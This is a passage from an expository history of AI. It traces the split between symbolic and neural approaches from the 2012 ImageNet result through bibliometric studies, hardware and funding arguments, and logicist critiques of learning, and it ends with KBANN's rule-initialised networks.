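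Statistical relational methods also did not suit the data that most researchers wanted to use. Like ILP systems, they generally need their data in symbolic form, and a photograph contains only brightness values. If each pixel of a small image of 100 by 100 pixels is an object, a single two-place relation between pixels has 100 million groundings, and nobody knows how to write a useful rule about individual pixels that defines a face or a handwritten 3. De Raedt and colleagues consider this reliance on symbolic data the most important difference between statistical relational systems and those that include neural networks, which are better suited to images and language. It was probably also the main reason the field stayed small, since machine learning was about to advance fastest on images and speech. DeepProbLog later addressed the problem by letting a neural network supply the probabilities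 of a ProbLog program's facts.

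## 2012 to 2020: Deep learning prevails and the split is measured

The breakthrough on images came in October 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The program then made five guesses at the category of each new photograph, and its error was the percentage of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. ImageNet (2012) published these results:

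| Entry | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training photographs | neural network | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, with only the supplied photographs | neural network | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | designed features | 26.2% |
| Oxford | designed features | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | designed features | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | designed features | 29.6% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built SuperVision at the University of Toronto. Accounts of the contest usually compare its 15.3% error rate with the runner-up's 26.2%, which slightly overstates the network's lead because of the extra photographs. Without them it still led by almost ten percentage points, while less than one point separated the next three teams.

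### Learned features replace designed ones

The losing teams also used statistical learning. Oxford's program, for example, measured the edges and colours in many small patches of a photograph and summarized them in a long list of numbers. A support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, then learned to tell the categories apart. But people had chosen which features to measure, through years of research.

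SuperVision also learned its features, starting from the raw pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each with a weight for every colour value in an 11 × 11 pixel patch. In an operation called convolution, the network slides each filter across the photograph and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it anywhere. The layer's 290,400 units therefore share 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights, whereas the layer would need 105 million if each unit had its own. Later layers combine the filters' outputs into detectors for larger shapes.

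Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks to read postal codes in the late 1980s, using 9,298 handwritten digits. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attribute the long delay that followed to a lack of labelled data and computing power. Their network trained for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games.

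SuperVision also used a different activation function. The one Hinton used in 1986 flattens out when a unit's total input, x, is large. At x = 5 its slope is only 0.007, so gradient descent hardly moves the weights. SuperVision's units output x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the slope is 1 for any positive x. In a smaller test, a network with this function reached the same training error six times as fast as one with an older function that flattens out.

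Overfitting was also a problem. Naming one of 1,000 categories provides about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels provide about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. To reduce overfitting, Krizhevsky and his co-authors made 2,048 variants of each photograph by cropping and reflecting it, and switched off random units during training, a technique called dropout.

Shortly before the contest, according to the prologue, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, describes an earlier dispute over mathematical guarantees. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck at an inferior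 solution. Neural networks lack this guarantee, and reviewers held that against them. In 2007, after NIPS, a major machine learning conference, rejected their papers, neural network researchers held their own session nearby and bused the audience in. LeCun argued that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

The 2012 contest settled a dispute within statistical learning. No logic-based program took part, and the contest tested none of the things such programs did well. The result still weakened the case for logic-based programs, because it suggested that a program performs better when people stop telling it what to look for. Over the following years, deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, also replaced hand-designed features in speech recognition and translation.

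### Two groups in the citations

Cardon and his co-authors also tried to measure the division between the traditions. In February 2018 they collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" from Web of Science, a database of scientific literature. Among the 100 authors these publications cite most often, they linked any two whom the same publications regularly cite. They then used a community-detection algorithm to find groups of authors with many links within each group and few between groups.

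The algorithm found two groups, one centred on Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton, and another that includes McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell. The first group also contains Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the SVM, and Leo Breiman, a statistician known for decision trees. Neither was a connectionist, and SVM researchers had been the main opponents of neural networks. The boundary therefore separates symbolic AI from statistical learning as a whole, which fits Belle's description of a deduction camp and a learning camp.

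Co-citation shows which authors are cited together, but not why. A paper that cites both McCarthy and Hinton but dismisses McCarthy adds the same link between them as one that combines their methods. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle appear in the symbolic group even though they are famous for attacking symbolic AI. The study also pools publications from several decades, so some of the separation may arise only because papers tend to cite authors who were prominent at the same time. The limit of 100 authors also favours founders over members of small fields that worked on both sides, such as statistical relational learning.

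### How keywords shape the history

To follow the rivalry over time, Cardon's team assembled two more collections by keyword. The "symbolic" collection has 65,522 publications matching terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog". The "connectionist" collection has 106,278 matching terms such as "perceptron", "artificial neural network" and "deep learning". For each period from 1935 to 2005, the team compared how many cited publications each collection had, adjusting for the size of the database. Connectionist work led in the early years, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work regained a clear lead in the mid-1990s.

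The last change is surprising, because it came more than 15 years before the ImageNet result. A vision researcher interviewed for the study describes the same years as a "colossal" winter for neural networks, when only about five laboratories in the world could get them to work. The most likely explanation is that Web of Science covers all the sciences, so engineers and chemists could have been using many small networks while machine learning conferences were rejecting papers about them. The early lead is also hard to interpret, because nobody used the terms "perceptron" or "deep learning" in the 1940s. The count for those years probably depends on later papers that cite McCulloch and Pitts as predecessors.

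*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), the English version, also provides the full lists of search terms, and some of the boundaries are odd. The symbolic list includes "minimax", a term that statisticians use too, and any publication that contains both "planning" and "logic" counts as symbolic. Papers on inductive logic programming (ILP) also count as symbolic because the name contains "logic programming", although ILP is a form of learning. Neither list includes "Bayesian network", "support vector machine" or "statistical relational learning", so the comparison omits most statistical learning outside neural networks and much of the work that joined logic with probability. Terms also go out of fashion, so if companies stopped calling their rule-based software an "expert system", symbolic work would seem to decline even if they kept using the software. The broad rise and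 fall is probably real, since it matches the history of funding and conferences, but the ratio of 106,278 to 65,522 means very little.

### Topics, companies and hybrids

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) measured the diversity of AI research without choosing keywords for each tradition. They analysed the abstracts of AI papers on arXiv, an online repository, up to August 2020. An algorithm sorted the vocabulary into 750 topics, of which they kept 557. One of their measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher number means that research is more concentrated. For example, four topics with 25% each give 0.25, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.52.

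Topic diversity rose strongly after 2012 until about 2017, when it levelled off. This rise doesn't mean that the traditions grew closer, because using deep learning for medical scans, translation and computer security adds topics even if every paper uses the same method. Over the same period, the share of topics associated with symbolic techniques fell. In a presentation summarized in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the same research group reported that older statistical topics had also declined relative to deep learning.

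The few researchers who combined the two traditions were almost absent from the main conferences. Sarker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence: Current Trends*, found 43 neurosymbolic papers at five leading AI conferences between 2011 and 2020. Only one appeared before 2016, and 15 appeared in 2020. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) had four that year, among 1,900 papers. They judged papers mainly by their abstracts and acknowledge that they may have missed some. They also found that 22 of the papers used first-order logic and only 3 used propositional logic, so McCarthy's 1988 complaint about "propositional fixation" no longer applied to most of this work.

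*Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024* (Colelough and Regli, 2025) covers later years with a search of five databases. On Google Scholar, the search found 53 neurosymbolic publications from 2020 and 236 from 2023, the peak year. This growth was rapid, but 236 is only about an eighth of the number of papers that NeurIPS alone accepted in 2020. Some of the growth may come from researchers adopting the word "neurosymbolic" for work they would previously have called something else.

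The five databases together returned 1,428 records for 2020 to 2024. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 392, and only 167 of those had public code. After reading these, Colelough and Regli kept 158 and sorted them into overlapping categories:

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and inference | 99 | 63% |
| Knowledge representation | 70 | 44% |
| Logic and reasoning | 55 | 35% |
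| Explainability and trustworthiness | 44 | 28% |
| Systems that monitor their own reasoning | 8 | 5% |

The figure for explainability is surprisingly low, given that advocates of neurosymbolic systems often present explainability as a main advantage. Only Google's geometry program AlphaGeometry belonged to all of the first four categories. Requiring public code may have excluded theoretical papers and so lowered the share for logic.

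These studies show that symbolic topics became less prominent within AI research and that few papers at the main conferences tried to combine the two traditions, but they don't explain why. None of them counts how often papers in one tradition cite papers in the other, which would be the most direct measure of separation.

### Hardware

A layer of a neural network does regular arithmetic. In SuperVision, a layer of 4,096 units that receives 4,096 inputs needs almost 17 million multiplications, none of which depends on another's result, so a GPU can do thousands of them at once. Prolog's search is much less regular. It has to find Alice's child Bob before it can look for Bob's children, and the number of branches changes from one query to the next.

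In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep networks, which were slow to gain recognition. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

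Hardware can explain why deep learning succeeded when it did, but not why symbolic AI had already lost its lead. Hooker notes that in the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project and other special machines were designed for Prolog or LISP, the main languages of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI declined anyway. Cardon and his colleagues say this was because expert systems produced little in areas such as speech and pattern recognition, and because the LISP machines sold with them were very expensive while personal computers were getting cheaper. The decline was well under way by the early 1990s, long before anyone trained networks on GPUs.

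Hardware may do more to keep the traditions apart now. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have many users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could lead researchers to neglect better alternatives. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for hardware still in development and so creating a market for it. Existing hardware can hold back unusual neural networks too. Capsule networks, which Hinton helped to invent, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. It is hard to say how much logic-based learning has lost in this way, because nobody knows how well it would do with hardware that suited it equally well.

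### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the outcome would have been much the same for any method that relied on human knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods that depend on what people know about a problem. He argues that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. SuperVision fits this pattern well, since Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected better results simply from faster GPUs and larger datasets.

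Sutton names two methods that scale with computation, search and learning. Theorem provers and rule learners use search, so his argument is not against symbols as such. But the benefit of extra computation depends on the size of the search. Each possible condition triples the number of rules, so a learner that tries every rule can consider only about two more conditions with ten times as much computation.

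The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarizes his objection as the claim that search and learning succeeded in Sutton's examples only because people designed suitable architectures for them. Convolution supports this. Someone had to realize that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph, and this idea made SuperVision's first layer about 3,000 times smaller. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks build in convolution, so the disagreement is over how much structure people should build in, and what kind.

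Convolution is a general assumption that makes learning easier, and it contains no information about what a cat looks like. A logical variable is similar, since it lets a rule apply to any object. Sutton's argument is therefore stronger against handwritten knowledge, such as the volunteers' 96 formulas about a university department, than against programs that learn rules. His examples also come from areas where more data were available or where, as in chess and Go, a program could generate them by playing itself. Progol had only 42 compounds to learn from, and more computation would not have provided others.

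### Benchmarks, conferences and training

Before 2012, researchers could reject neural networks for lacking guarantees or giving no insight. A benchmark replaced such arguments with a single number that everyone could compare. Cardon and his colleagues describe this as a deliberate strategy by neural network researchers, who wanted methods to be judged by how well they predicted on large collections of real data.

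The choice of benchmark also determined which methods could compete. The ImageNet contest ranked methods by their average error on photographs and supplied over a thousand labelled examples per category. Rule learners that need symbolic data couldn't enter, and learning from a few examples or producing a rule that people can check earned no points. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since recognizing objects matters and symbolic methods had failed at it for decades. But success in such contests is weak evidence of ability on tasks like the grandparent problem, and researchers who worked on those tasks had no comparable number to show.

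The programming languages that students learned had kept the groups apart even earlier. According to Hooker, until the mid-1990s AI students were expected to master LISP, Prolog or both. These languages were awkward for neural networks, so most neural network researchers used lower-level languages such as C++. Good software for deep learning became available only in the 2000s.

Neurosymbolic researchers have had their own annual workshop since 2005, where they could publish without having to convince anyone outside the field. Their near-absence from the main conferences before 2016 could reflect hostile reviewers, weak results or a lack of submissions. Sarker and his colleagues had no data on rejected papers, so we can't tell which from their counts. LeCun's experience shows that reviewers did sometimes reject a whole approach, although his later prevailed.

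### Money

Industrial funding has probably widened the gap. Klinger and his colleagues found that companies accounted for about 10% of institutional participation in AI papers, ten times their share in other fields on arXiv. Compared with other institutions, companies published more on computer vision, language, advertising and GPU programming, and less on symbolic techniques. They also published more on topics related to shared code, which makes their methods easier for others to adopt.

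When the team compared random samples of 1,000 papers, company research was less diverse on every measure. The evidence was weaker for individual organizations. After adjusting for the number of papers, the team found that companies' research was clearly narrower than other organizations' in only five of 18 versions of the analysis. The organizations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. If leading universities specialize in the same way, companies' need for profit can't be the whole explanation.

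The order of events also suggests that funding mostly reinforced changes already under way. Between 1964 and 1974, the three leading symbolic AI laboratories received 75% of the AI funding from ARPA and the US Air Force, according to figures that Cardon and his co-authors cite. Symbolic AI later lost its lead despite this advantage. From 1995 to 2007, the main supporter of the remaining neural network researchers was a single Canadian institute, CIFAR. Google, Facebook and Baidu invested heavily once neural networks could make use of the data these companies already had. Their investment paid for larger datasets and faster computers, which improved the networks further and made it harder for methods without such resources to catch up.

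## 2017 to 2026: What each tradition says the other overlooks

By 2017 deep learning had most of the money and the best results on photographs and speech. Some logicists argued that it was not learning at all. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute made this argument in a 2018 chapter with Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel. As Information Age reported, they relied on how teachers since Euclid have tested whether a student has learned a function. The student has to get the values right and also prove things about the function.

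A calculus student might have to prove that 4x − 5 approaches 7 as x approaches 3. The distance between 4x − 5 and 7 is four times the distance between x and 3, so moving x close enough to 3 makes the first distance as small as anyone could want. A neural network trained on values of 4x − 5 may well output 6.996 when x is 2.999, but it produces only the number and gives no reason why the values must keep approaching 7.

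### Learning as coming to know

In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu extend this demand beyond mathematics. An agent learns a statement only if it believes the statement, the statement is true, and the agent has a justification that it can express and others can inspect. This is the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. By this standard a neural network learns nothing, because it contains no statements to believe. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu take the same view of every approach that isn't built on declarative statements in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI.

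*A Theory of Machine Learning* (Kim and Kang, 2024) proposes a much weaker test, under which a machine learns a function when it successfully computes that function. The networks that Hara and Watanabe proved correct on every finite family in their domain would pass this test for "grandparent". They would fail Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's test because the checker, not the network, produces the proof.

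The disagreement is partly about a word, but justification matters whenever a learner generalizes beyond its data. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a learner receives the numbers 1 to 5 with the values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and must find the function. Both n² and n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) fit. For n = 6, the first gives 36 and the second gives 156. A program that outputs 36 may be right, but the five pairs alone don't justify its answer.

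The philosopher Edmund Gettier pointed out a well-known weakness in this definition in 1963. In his example, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where Brown is, but he validly infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones is driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers deny that he knows it, since he is right only by luck. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reply that Smith does know it, but weakly. They grade belief and knowledge on a scale from −5 to 5, where 5 means "certain" and 1 means "more likely than not". They place Smith at level 1 in one passage and at level 2 in another.

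Grading the belief doesn't make it less lucky, and doing so narrows the gap with statistical learning. If an argument that makes a conclusion merely more likely than not can produce knowledge, so can a PAC bound, a proof that a learner's error is probably small. The remaining difference is that only the researchers have this argument.

### From a question to a proof

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call their kind of learning "ex nihilo", Latin for "from nothing", because it needs no large dataset. The agent picks something to learn, turns it into a question, and looks for a proof or argument that answers it. The agent then adds the answer to its knowledge and starts again.

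Their main example is a dinner party. Robert arrives at a stone mansion to dine with hosts he has never met. A server fills one of his glasses from a bottle labelled "Louis Roederer" and calls the drink his aperitif. Robert doesn't recognize the name, but from the bubbles, the French label and the setting, he infers that he is drinking expensive Champagne. He has three empty glasses left and knows that one is for water, so he infers that at least two more wines are coming. He also infers that his hosts know what impression their house makes, and therefore know that he believes they are wealthy.

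The last inference is about beliefs, so it requires an intensional logic. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's program, ShadowReasoner, handles such logics by alternating between an ordinary first-order prover and rules that first-order logic lacks. Suppose its premises are "Robert knows that the house is a mansion" and "if the house is a mansion, its owners are wealthy", and it has to prove that the owners are wealthy:

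1. The program replaces the whole first premise with a single meaningless symbol, because it contains "knows". The first-order prover then looks for a proof and finds none.
2. The program applies a rule about knowledge, that whatever someone knows is true. This adds "the house is a mansion" to the premises.
3. It calls the first-order prover again, which now finds the proof.

If the extra rules add nothing new, the program gives up.

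The replacement in step 1, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call shadowing, hides the belief behind a symbol so that the prover can't substitute one term for another inside it. If the host is the mayor, first-order logic allows "the mayor" to replace "the host" anywhere. But Robert may believe that the host is wealthy without believing that the mayor is, because he may not know that they are the same person. Writing out all the rules about belief in first-order logic also avoids this error, but it can be extremely slow.

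ShadowReasoner took about 0.1 milliseconds to prove, in first-order logic alone, that Robert's drink was an aperitif. It took about 0.9 seconds to prove that Robert believes his host is wealthy, that the host believes Robert believes this, and that Robert believes the host believes it. The proof about beliefs took about 9,000 times as long, but two small examples show little about how the time grows with the number of premises. The published algorithm also assumes that the first-order prover returns "no" whenever there is no proof. No program can always do that, so a working version needs a time limit.

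### Is this learning or only reasoning?

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that any process that gives an agent new knowledge deserves to count as learning, even if, as in Robert's case, the conclusions were already implicit in the premises. This is reasonable, since a mathematician who proves a theorem learns something even though the axioms already entailed it. But discovering what "grandparent" means is different, because the facts about who is whose parent don't entail the definition. Deduction can show that some premises contradict each other, but it can't determine which one to give up.

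Learning "from nothing" still starts with a good deal that people have already learned. In the simulation, people supplied the premises. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also leave a mechanism for generating questions to a fuller treatment, so the simulation demonstrates only the proof-search part of the loop. The encyclopedia likewise assumes that a human designer studies the world, writes the agent's first beliefs, and makes sure they are true in a formal model of that world.

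This also affects the demand that conclusions be true. When an imagined critic asks why ShadowReasoner's conclusions should be true, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu answer that "truth is what the system knows". But a system given the premise that the hosts own the mansion will count false conclusions as knowledge if the hosts have only rented it. A neural network depends on correct training labels in much the same way.

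Many everyday inferences aren't deductions. In another of Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's examples, a camper named Herman sees a light crossing the night sky. He rules out an alien spacecraft, since the papers would be full of sightings, and a jet, since the light moves too fast. When he notices that it blocks out the stars behind it, he concludes that it is a satellite. The last clue is weak, because a jet would block out stars too. They want machines to find and check arguments of this kind, but their simulation doesn't include one.

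### Their objections to inductive logic programming

ILP also uses logic and produces new rules, so Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give four reasons why it doesn't satisfy them:

- **It requires entailment.** If a man in a FedEx cap walks up to a house with a small box, a delivery is probably coming, but nothing entails it. It may be Halloween, or he may be a burglar in disguise.
- **It leaves out analogy.** Someone who has seen a postal worker deliver parcels can expect a FedEx courier to do the same.
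- **It restricts what a hypothesis can express.** A pupil who notices that 8 = 5 + 3 and 10 = 7 + 3 may guess that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu think the natural form of this guess is an infinite list of equations.
- **It ignores most of thinking.** Real learners also plan, decide what to observe next, and communicate with teachers.

The objection about entailment is the best of these, and researchers have partly accepted it, by tolerating errors and attaching probabilities to rules. The example about primes fails. Once the background knowledge defines a sum of two primes, one Horn clause expresses the guess:

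`sum_of_two_primes(N) :- even(N), N > 2.`

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu add that the teacher has beliefs about what the pupil believes. This is a better example, because Horn clauses have no operator for belief. The objection about planning applies to ILP's definition but not to everything people have built with it. The Robot Scientist, for instance, proposed hypotheses and ran experiments to test them.

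Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that, in their experience, many statistical researchers don't know what a logical system is, so the two explain their ideas using dinner parties as an example. They have no survey to support this claim.

They also doubt that anyone could build learning ex nihilo from neural networks, Bayesian methods or reinforcement learning, since none of these contains a logical system, but they offer no proof. In their own encyclopedia entry, they accept that a neural network with a suitable architecture can carry out arbitrary computation, which would include running ShadowReasoner. It is harder to say whether training could ever produce such a network.

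### Learning by reading

The encyclopedia entry, whose text dates from 2018, also observes that AI textbooks take a function-based view of learning, in which the learner receives pairs of inputs and outputs and has to find the function that links them. It argues that this view can't account for reading, a claim that language models have since put to the test. Reading is probably how the entry's readers learn most of what they know, and without it a machine gets its knowledge only if people enter it by hand.

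Language models are a strong counterexample, because their basic training fits a function to pairs made from text. The sentence "Alice is Bob's parent" yields the pairs "Alice" and "is", "Alice is" and "Bob's", and "Alice is Bob's" and "parent". For each pair, training adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more probable. From an enormous amount of text, the model learns facts that nobody entered by hand. The entry's test of reading is what the reader can do afterwards, such as answer and justify test questions or write a convincing paper. The claim, which was qualified with "at least for the foreseeable future", has not held up, because today's language models can do these things.

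The demand for justification is harder to dismiss. Training rewards a model equally for predicting the true and false sentences in its training text, so a fluent answer is not in itself evidence of knowledge. Models also need far more text than a human reader does. But a model can use a new document as soon as someone puts it in the input, without changing its weights. This largely answers McCarthy's 1988 complaint that there was no obvious way to tell a trained network a new fact, although the fact is lost when the input is cleared unless other software stores it.

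### The case against logic

Some of the strongest critics of logic-based AI once worked on it. Eugene Charniak, who published an AI textbook with Drew McDermott in 1985, wrote programs that translated English into first-order logic. By 1993 he had switched to statistics. According to the encyclopedia, he declared at a 2006 conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary that logicist AI was dying, while McCarthy defended it.

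*Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, by Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, summarizes the usual complaints about symbolic systems. People have to write the rules by hand, real data are often too noisy or incomplete for such rules, and the search can become unmanageable as problems grow. Symbolic programs also can't learn from raw images or sound. Rule learners such as Popper partly address the complaints about handwritten rules and noise, but not the one about images and sound.

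In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle quotes several critics before replying to them. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski recalls that early vision programs worked in a "blocks world", where every object was a rectangular solid with the same paint and the lighting never changed. The programs failed on real scenes, whose shapes, surfaces and lighting vary too much for a handwritten description. Yann LeCun objects that the best learning methods follow the slope of a loss function, which is hard to reconcile with symbolic reasoning.

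In an earlier version of *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle also responds to Geoffrey Hinton, who compared research on symbols to research on petrol engines. Hinton's more serious argument is that crows solve puzzles without language, by changing the strengths of connections between neurons, so an artificial network should be able to learn complicated things in the same way.

Belle himself describes a problem that makes logical programs brittle, meaning they fail in situations their programmers didn't foresee. Pushing a blue box leaves it blue, but a program can't infer this unless some rule covers it. The push also leaves countless other things unchanged, and it works only if the agent is strong enough, has its hands free, and so on. Listing all of this looks hopeless. A common solution is to assume that the listed causes are the only ones, which makes the task manageable, but someone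 still has to list them correctly.

### How flexible is logic?

Belle's general reply is that the critics consider only classical logic, where every statement is either true or false. In fuzzy logic, "Ann is tall" can be true to degree 0.6. One common rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, so 0.6 and 0.4 yield 0.4. This rule suits vague words better than uncertain facts. If "Ann is tall" and "Ann is not tall" are both true to degree 0.5, their conjunction is also true to degree 0.5, but the probability of a contradiction is 0.

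For uncertain facts there are probabilistic logics, and some can express things that ordinary statistical models can't. Belle gives this formula:

α ∧ Pr(β) > Pr(γ) ∧ Pr(γ) ≤ 0.6

The formula means that α is true, β is more probable than γ, and the probability of γ is at most 0.6. Many probability distributions fit this description. Leaving the choice open is useful to a doctor who is sure that a patient has one of two diseases but has no basis for assigning a probability to each. ProbLog and Markov logic lack this flexibility, because each model defines a single distribution.

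The variables in a logical formula such as f(x) ≤ y² can range over all the natural or real numbers, so logic isn't limited to finite lists of objects either. Engineers use solvers for such formulas to verify systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. Formulas can also carry continuous weights. In one of Belle's examples, x lies between −5 and 5 and has weight x²/2. The total weight is the area under that curve, about 41.7, and the area where x is above 3 is about 16.3. The probability that x is above 3 is therefore 16.3/41.7, or about 0.39.

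Belle calls LeCun's view of gradients uninformed, because probabilities attached to logical formulas do have slopes. The burglar alarm program shows this. If b, e and h are the probabilities of a burglary, of an earthquake and of Mary hearing the alarm, she calls with probability

h × (b + (1 − b) × e).

The slope with respect to b is h × (1 − e) = 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, so gradient descent can adjust b. This answers LeCun only for the numbers, because the formula assumes the rules are given. Systems such as ∂ILP and ANDRE use gradients to find rules too, but they require choosing the candidate rules in advance.

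Belle replies to Hinton's argument about crows that aeroplanes fly without feathers, and that people built calculators long before they understood neurons. He adds that supporters of symbolic AI never explicitly claimed that minds contain symbols. This is historically wrong, since Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed exactly that. The aeroplane analogy is still enough for his purpose, because it separates the question of how brains work from that of how to build a useful machine.

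Together, the replies show that logic is a much larger subject than its critics assume, but not that any single logic meets all the complaints. Belle answers vagueness with one logic, uncertainty with another and exceptions with a third, and the most expressive ones are the hardest to compute with, as Abadi and Halpern found for logics of probability. His main answer on perception is to let a neural network supply the truth values or probabilities, which implies that logic can't do this part alone.

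### Marcus, Bengio and the case for combining

In 2019 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio debated the future of AI in Montreal. Bougzime and colleagues quote their central disagreement. Marcus thought it unrealistic to expect "a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning". Bengio replied that step-by-step reasoning was possible "while staying in a deep learning framework".

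Marcus had argued in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that recognizing the syllables of a sentence is not the same as understanding it. His strongest argument, which he has made since the 1990s, is about cases unlike the training data. Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every training example is even, so it ends in 0. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Because the last input is always 0, its weights never change, and the last output unit learns to give 0. If the input is 1111, the network will probably answer 1110. The rule "the output is X if the input is X" covers every digit because it has a variable.

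The example is convincing for that network but not for all networks. If the same weights process every digit, as in convolution, what the network learns from the first three digits also applies to the fourth. Bengio accepted that data unlike the training data are a serious problem and said in 2021 that "we need a new learning theory", but he wanted to solve the problem within deep learning. The best reason to do so is that a separate reasoning program depends on the symbols it receives. In a single network, training can use an error in the final answer to correct every earlier stage, including the concepts used to reach it. A combined system can do the same only if its reasoning is differentiable, as gradient descent requires.

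Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, accept much of the case against pure logic. They agree that nobody has complete knowledge of most real domains, that few useful statements are true without exception, and that logical methods work poorly with sensory data. Their example of sensory data is a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, for which there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities.

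They also list six weaknesses of purely neural systems: poor structured reasoning, a need for large amounts of data, difficulty in using expert knowledge, opacity, a lack of guarantees, and failure when conditions change. The lack of guarantees is the strongest point. A network assigns probabilities to outcomes, so it can always predict one that breaks a rule. Even a small error rate matters in a long argument. If each step is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps is error-free only 37% of the time. A program that checks every step can catch such mistakes. But it checks only the formal version of a problem, and Belle and Marcus acknowledge that language models can make mistakes when translating ordinary questions into that form.

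Belle and Marcus conclude that neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. Their main reason is that reliable answers about the world require an explicit model of it. Henry Kautz, whom Belle quotes, thinks a language model with reasoning tools would be sufficient for true AI.

The claim of necessity is hard to assess because Belle and Marcus use "neurosymbolic" so broadly. They apply it to Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, which uses a proof assistant to check its work, and to chatbots that run computer code. They even consider AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, neurosymbolic in spirit because its design includes geometric constraints. By that standard SuperVision's convolution might qualify too, and hardly any successful system could count against their claim. A narrower claim would be that no network can reason reliably on unfamiliar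 problems without an external solver or checker. The studies of language models that Belle and Marcus cite date from 2022 to 2025, and newer models are much better at mathematics and long tasks.

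## 1994 to 2026: Neural networks trained with logical knowledge

Researchers were building hybrids decades before Marcus and Bengio debated them. One of the first was KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin described in full in 1994. KBANN turns handwritten rules into the starting weights of a neural network, then trains it by backpropagation. The rules only need to be roughly right, because training can correct them.

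KBANN turns each rule into a unit. An ordinary condition gets a weight of 4 and a negated one a weight of −4. The threshold is 4 times the number of ordinary conditions, minus 2. For the rule "it flies if it is a bird, is healthy and is not a penguin", the threshold is 6. A healthy sparrow gives a total of 8, which is 2 above the threshold, and the activation function turns this into 0.88. A healthy penguin gives 8 − 4 = 4, which is 2 below the threshold and becomes 0.12. Before training, the unit therefore approximates the rule. KBANN also adds connections with weights near zero from other inputs, so that training can add conditions the rules left out.

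Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. They had 106 sequences of 57 letters, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature. The rules demanded so many exact matches that they rejected all 53 promoters. Each learning method trained on 105 sequences and classified the remaining one, and the test repeated this for every sequence:

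| Method | Errors (of 106) |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Ordinary network with backpropagation | 8 |
| A biologist's specialized method | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour (copy the most similar example) | 13 |
| ID3, a decision-tree learner | 19 |
| The rules alone | 53 |

Although the rules missed every promoter, they halved the network's errors, presumably because they showed which positions in the sequence matter. But the difference is only four sequences, so it is weak evidence of how much rules help in general.

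### Networks that carry out deductions

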